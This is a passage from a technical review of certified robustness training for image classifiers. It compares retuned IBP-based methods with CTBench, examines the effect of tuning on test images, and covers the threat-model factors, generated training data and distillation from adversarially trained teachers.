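1. Train a network with some combination of settings, and measure its natural accuracy and the share of images that fast bounds can certify.
2. Fit a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to each of the two accuracies, to predict the results of untried settings and how uncertain those predictions are.
3. Try the settings with the largest expected increase in hypervolume, the area of the accuracy plot that the front dominates. A network at (80, 60) dominates an area of 4,800. Adding one at (70, 64) increases this by 280, while adding one at (75, 58) changes nothing.
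4. Stop after 100 trials, run the search with three random seeds, and merge the results.
5. Certify the networks on the merged front with a complete verifier, skipping near-duplicates.

The search also set minimum accuracies, such as 60 per cent natural and 40 per cent certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Without these minimums, it could have wasted trials on networks that were effectively adversarially trained.

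The table shows CTBench's networks next to comparable ones from the new fronts. Each cell gives natural and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Setting | Method | CTBench | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
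| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The older methods gained a lot in places. At CIFAR-10 2/255, CROWN-IBP improved by almost nine points in natural accuracy and four in certified accuracy, though part of this may come from using the original, slower form of its loss. Kaulen and colleagues trace much of the improvement in IBP and CROWN-IBP to an old setting that later work had dropped. The original IBP recipe used the loss

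$$\kappa L_{\text{nat}} + (1-\kappa)L_{\text{ver}},$$

where $L_{\text{nat}}$ is the loss on the unperturbed image and $\kappa$ falls as the radius grows. Keeping $\kappa$ high for longer gave better trade-offs.

The newer methods are still clearly ahead at small radii. SABR tends to be better for high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, progress has nearly stalled, and all four methods, including plain IBP, contribute to the combined front. Shi and colleagues' 2021 IBP network had a certified accuracy of 34.97 per cent, and no retuned network in the table exceeds that by more than 0.4 points. CTBench found the same on MNIST at 0.3, where better tuning cut the best recent method's lead over IBP from 0.52 points to 0.15.

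These results also cast doubt on comparisons of other network properties, especially rankings among the certified methods. Mao and colleagues counted unstable neurons at CIFAR-10 2/255 in a CROWN-IBP network that performs far below the best that method can achieve. The retuned network may have quite different internals, perhaps closer to SABR's, but no one has measured them. A fairer test would measure each property along the whole front, or compare networks with equal natural accuracy. The difference in propagation tightness between certified and PGD networks is more reliable because it spans orders of magnitude.

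### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images for the results above, as is usual in the field. To check what difference this makes, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test images. The fronts tuned on test images strictly dominated those tuned on validation images for every method at 2/255, and almost always did at 8/255.

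Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations "substantially overestimated" how well certified networks generalise. They show the difference as curves and don't give a single figure for it. Part of the difference may instead come from having less training data, since the network never trains on the held-out fifth.

Chance alone can inflate the best score considerably. Suppose 100 settings are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the largest that Kaulen and colleagues saw between seeds. The best of the 100 would then score about 1.25 points above the true average. When they retrained the networks on their fronts with three seeds, some dominated others, so a few had got onto the front by luck. They treat only differences of more than 0.5 points as meaningful.

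Many published improvements are smaller than that, especially at 8/255 and on MNIST. The large gains from retuning, such as those of SABR on TinyImageNet, are much too big to be due to chance. CTBench tuned its certified networks through long searches on the test images, so certification probably lowers accuracy somewhat more than its figures show.

### How much of the cost comes from loose bounds?

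If certified networks lose accuracy because loose interval bounds impose extra restrictions, using less interval training, as MTL-IBP does, should recover accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the MTL-IBP network has 11.3 points more natural accuracy and 8.4 points more certified accuracy than the IBP network. At 8/255, the gains are 5.8 and 0.1 points. Loose bounds therefore seem to explain much of the accuracy loss at small radii, but less of it at large ones.

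SortNet obtains its proofs in another way. It is built so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value, so certifying an image only requires comparing the two highest scores. At a radius of 8/255, each score can move by at most 8/255, so a lead of more than 16/255 guarantees the prediction. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) uses the best published SortNet as its reference on CIFAR-10. That network has a certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent and a natural accuracy of 54.84 per cent.

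SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 is about five points above the best in CTBench, so the stall at that radius is a limit of current IBP-based training and not of certification in general. But its natural accuracy is almost the same as MTL-IBP's, so avoiding interval bounds didn't remove the loss of natural accuracy. SortNet's architecture is itself severely restrictive. SortNet also does worse at small radii. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists it at 67.72 per cent natural and 56.94 per cent certified accuracy at 2/255, both far below MTL-IBP's.

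Randomised smoothing gives up at least as much accuracy to certify against perturbations of this type. Mao and colleagues cite a recent version that reached at best 14.57 per cent certified accuracy at 8/255, with a natural accuracy of 39.86 per cent.

### The threat model and the data

In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared four older certified methods with adversarial training to find when certified training falls furthest behind, evaluating all of them with AutoAttack. The best certified method trailed by up to 25 points in natural accuracy and 15 in adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, and by up to 35 and 20 points on TinyImageNet. Later methods have narrowed these gaps considerably. In CTBench, MTL-IBP trails PGD in natural accuracy by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 11 on TinyImageNet.

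They also built an artificial task in which the cost can't come from the task itself. The two classes are points on two spheres with the same centre, in ten dimensions, with radii that differ by 20. If perturbations are shorter than 10, the perturbed classes never overlap, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, either adversarially or with COAP, a certified method based on the DeepZ relaxation, and varied three factors:

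- Direction: they allowed perturbations only along a few random directions, then added more. With more directions, it becomes likelier that one of them points towards the other class. With perturbations of length 5, COAP fell behind by up to 25 points in natural accuracy and 45 in adversarial accuracy. A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 gave gaps of up to 15 and 5 points.
- Radius: the gap between the two methods grew steadily with the perturbation radius, both on the spheres and on CIFAR-10.
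- Margin: bringing the two spheres closer together at a fixed radius widened the gap to as much as 30 points in natural accuracy and 35 in adversarial accuracy.

In the experiment on directions, a perfect solution existed and adversarial training got much closer to it with the same network, so the extra errors must come from certified training. This is good evidence that the shape of the perturbation set and the distance between classes, as well as the radius, affect how much accuracy is lost. It also fits the small drop in accuracy on MNIST, where the classes are easy to separate.

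De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose unstable neurons as the link. All three factors increased the number of unstable neurons during training, and relaxations such as DeepZ are loose only at those neurons. They point out that nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence is a correlation. The explanation also fits IBP less well, because IBP loses precision in the linear layers too. Another reason is that CTBench's MTL-IBP network has more unstable neurons than its IBP network but is more accurate.

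One of their results conflicts with CTBench. On MNIST at radius 0.1, their best certified network had higher adversarial accuracy than their adversarially trained one, but in CTBench the network adversarially trained with PGD beat all six certified networks. CTBench trained that network at twice the test radius, which may have made it a stronger baseline.

### Would more training data help?

A robust network has to classify a whole box around each image correctly, which may take more examples to learn. Altstidl and colleagues tested this with images generated by a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. In each pass over the data, 70 per cent of the images were generated and the rest were real. They used four architectures that, like SortNet, limit how much each layer can amplify a change. Each cell gives natural and certified accuracy in per cent. LOT and GloroNet are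 certified for a Euclidean distance of 36/255, so their rows are not comparable with the others.

| Network | Real images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net, 8/255 | 57.19 / 34.00 | 62.02 / 37.53 |
| SortNet with dropout, 8/255 | 53.38 / 39.72 | 53.29 / 41.32 |
| SortNet without dropout, 8/255 | 54.81 / 36.50 | 54.75 / 41.78 |
| LOT, large | 76.62 / 64.39 | 81.42 / 69.05 |
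| GloroNet, large | 79.33 / 65.21 | 80.28 / 68.12 |

Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Without it, SortNet's generalisation gap on unperturbed images rose from 4.2 to 12.9 points in a shorter training run, and certified accuracy fell. Training with generated images made dropout unnecessary. Across the four architectures, certified accuracy tended to rise most where the extra images closed the largest generalisation gap. This is fairly strong evidence that overfitting had been limiting these networks' certified accuracy.

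The largest gain, 5.28 points for SortNet without dropout, is partly due to a weak starting point. The gain over the best published SortNet is 1.39 points. Natural accuracy rose by almost five points for ℓ∞-dist Net and LOT but didn't improve for SortNet. Altstidl and colleagues had the resources for only one run per configuration, and they estimate that a different seed or a small change in training can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.

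Adding generated images beyond about one million made little further difference to certified accuracy, whatever the size of the network. In earlier work on adversarial training, going from one million to 100 million images still added about 2.5 points.

More data doesn't seem to help IBP-based training. When Altstidl and colleagues added generated images to one of the expressive-loss methods, the family that includes MTL-IBP, performance became much worse. They did not pursue this further, so the cause could be poor tuning. But in CTBench, IBP did best at CIFAR-10 8/255 with no L1 penalty, which suggests that overfitting was not its main problem. If a network does about as badly on training images as on test images, closing the generalisation gap can't restore the lost accuracy.

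### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, so two studies from 2026 use them as teachers in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns both to predict the correct labels and to imitate a teacher's outputs. In these studies, the student also trains on interval bounds so that a verifier can certify it later.

De Palma's main method, CC-Dist, makes the student imitate the teacher's features, the activations just before the last layer. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's value for feature $i$ on the unperturbed image. The student's value under attack gets weight $1-\alpha$ and its IBP bounds get weight $\alpha$, which gives a lower value $l_i$ and an upper value $u_i$. The added penalty is proportional to

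$$\sum_i \max\big\{(l_i-t_i)^2,\,(u_i-t_i)^2\big\}.$$

For example, suppose a feature has $t=1$, a student value of 0.8 under attack, and IBP bounds of 0 and 3. With $\alpha=0.1$, the mixed values are 0.72 and 1.02, so the penalty is $0.28^2\approx0.08$. With $\alpha=1$, it is $(3-1)^2=4$. A small $\alpha$ therefore limits the effect of loose bounds on the penalty, so the student can still learn from the teacher.

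Melis and colleagues use the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. An ordinary adversarial loss always rewards a larger lead for the correct class. The teacher sets a finite target. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's "cat" logit should lead by $\ln 8\approx2.1$. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, but they support the idea with accuracy results and not with a direct measurement of smoothness.

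The student needs the attacked images to match its teacher's adversarial accuracy. At a perturbation size of 2/255, a student trained without any interval loss had an adversarial accuracy of 30.72 per cent when it copied the teacher only on unperturbed images. When it copied the teacher's answers while under attack, it reached 73.62 per cent, slightly above the teacher.

The next table compares both methods with CC-IBP, the loss that CC-Dist builds on, and with networks trained without a teacher in Kaulen and colleagues' search. The SABR entries are not the same points on its fronts as those shown earlier. Each cell again gives natural and certified accuracy in per cent.

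| Method | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 79.83 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 26.45 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SABR, retuned | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are averages of six runs. At CIFAR-10 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, their 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap for natural or certified accuracy, so the teacher evidently helps. At CIFAR-10 8/255, the intervals overlap for certified accuracy but not for natural accuracy. Distillation closes about two fifths of the gap in natural accuracy between CC-IBP and the teacher on TinyImageNet, a fifth at CIFAR-10 2/255 and a twentieth at 8/255.

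Careful tuning without a teacher works about as well as training with one. At CIFAR-10 2/255, the retuned SABR network matches CC-Dist. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP network has 2.5 points higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT and almost the same natural accuracy. The retuned networks were chosen through long searches on the test images, so their figures are optimistic. It is still an open question whether a teacher would improve a method that is already well tuned.

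Melis and colleagues also compared the two distillation methods in a single set-up, using the settings chosen for AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20 per cent of images and CC-Dist 59.80. CC-Dist averaged 64.43 per cent in De Palma's own experiments, so most of the 5.4-point difference probably comes from the settings and the teacher. With each method in its own set-up, AD-CERT has slightly higher certified accuracy and CC-Dist has higher natural accuracy, which may just mean that they balance the two differently.

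On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, the students in both studies are still 20 to 23 percentage points below their teachers in natural accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius, and suggests trying distillation on Lipschitz networks such as SortNet.
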